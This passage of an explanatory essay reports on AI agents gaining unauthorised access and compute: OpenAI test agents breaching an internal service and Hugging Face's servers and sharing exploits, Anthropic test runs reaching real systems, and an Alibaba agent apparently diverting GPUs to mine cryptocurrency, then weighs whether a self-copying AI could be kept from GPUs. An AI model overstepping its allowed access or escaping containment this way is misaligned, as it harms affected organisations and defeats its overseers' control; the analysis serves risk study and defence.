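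The amount was probably tiny, however. The agents used the machines to run commands, collect data and credentials, and pass on messages. The models themselves seem to have kept running on OpenAI's hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the case as "unauthorized resource acquisition" because the agent had no legitimate reason to reach the internet or Hugging Face's servers. That fairly describes the access the agents gained, but counting the case as a theft of AI hardware would be misleading.

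The intrusion is better evidence of why exclusion fails, because OpenAI blocked only the methods it had already seen. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over an internal service. It blocked the routes they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

The number of agents also mattered. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so even a very unlikely discovery had many chances to happen. Unlike people making independent attempts, the agents shared what they found. Once one found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours.

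The defenders did better at limiting how long the intrusion lasted. Dubach, in a blog post that draws on Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents they were a week later. But OpenAI had received a warning of unusual activity in its own systems on 27 June, and its on-call staff had advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

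In other incidents too, AI systems gained access they should not have had but took little computing power, as far as anyone has reported. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* lists probes of American government websites and an intrusion into Australia's public health insurance system. The list is probably incomplete, because OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations its models may have affected.

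*From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that most of the known break-ins happened during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and at first found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one run in 47,000. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so this figure doesn't measure how often models trying to escape would succeed. Even at that rate, a company that runs enough tests can expect some serious failures.

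### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest report of an AI system taking computing power for an unauthorised purpose comes from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), its paper on an agent called ROME, describes a burst of security alerts from the team's training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a configuration mistake, but the alerts kept recurring while an agent was running code.

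The paper reports that the agent diverted graphics processors from training to mining, although nobody had asked it to mine and its tasks did not require it. The paper does not state how many chips the agent used, how long it used them, or how much it earned. The text of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent only as "attempting" to mine, a weaker claim than those in the headline and the paper.

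There are other reasons for caution. The paper attributes the behavior to training by trial and error but describes it in a section on preparing training data, so it is not entirely clear whether the agent was ROME or one of the other models the team used to produce examples for it. Nobody outside the team seems to have confirmed the account. The paper calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect, which might mean that the agent mined to get resources for its task, or only that the mining was a by-product of its tool use.

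If the account is accurate, the agent took computing power without having to defeat a cloud provider's identity checks or quotas, because its developers had already given it access to the machines. The case also weakens the argument that owners will notice when someone diverts their graphics processors. The team's first warning came from a firewall that detected suspicious network traffic, not from a slowdown in training. The agent may have taken too little for anyone to notice, but an AI system that used the chips without contacting the outside world might not have set off any alert.

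### Could the world shut a self-copying AI out of the GPU supply?

In online discussions, people who study AI risk have argued about whether governments and companies could stop a self-copying AI from getting graphics processors. The optimists accept that it would be hard to stop such an AI from making money through crime, but think it would be easier to stop it from spending the money on computing, because somebody has to sell or rent it the machines. They also argue that the more copies it ran, the more traces it would leave for investigators.

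Others doubt that anyone could shut the AI down completely. Huge numbers of chips are already in private hands, and some sellers ask buyers very little about themselves. An AI with money could pay people to act for it. Some countries would probably refuse to adopt strict controls. If the AI ran as many separate groups, finding one would not necessarily lead investigators to the rest. Governments have had similar trouble eliminating criminal hacking networks.

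Both sides expect some limit to hold on how much computing power such an AI could get. They disagree mainly about whether it could be kept from getting any. The people who think complete shutdown would be hard don't claim that the AI would get even 5% of the world's graphics processors. They accept that the world could probably keep it out of most of the supply, and that its position would worsen as sellers handled newer chips more carefully.

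The record of theft supports that view, since 5% of the installed stock would be about 800,000 H100s, more than 3,000 times what Ho's fraud would rent today. Smuggling has come much closer to that share. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China amount to about 4% of the stock. The buyers must have spent billions of dollars, and they had a large country in which to use the chips. A state-backed group might have the same advantages, but a self-copying AI would start without the money or the country.

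Defenders could also stop a self-copying AI from growing without excluding it. To grow, it has to gain more than one new server, on average, for each one it loses:

new servers gained per server = servers gained per day × days it keeps each one

To use invented rates as an illustration, suppose each server lets the AI gain another every five days. If defenders take back each server after three days, each one yields 0.6 new servers on average, and an AI that started with 100 would use about 250 in total before losing them all. If it kept each server for ten days, each would yield two more, and every generation of servers would be twice as large as the last. Faster detection could therefore matter more than a stricter sign-up check.

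The debate about the GPU supply is mostly about an AI that has left its developer's hardware. In both the ROME case and the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI was still running on hardware that its developer had provided. An AI in that position would not need to steal or rent good chips, and cloud providers' controls on new customers would not limit its use of the chips it already had. The developer would have to limit that use by controlling what the AI could run on the company's machines and checking what those machines were doing.
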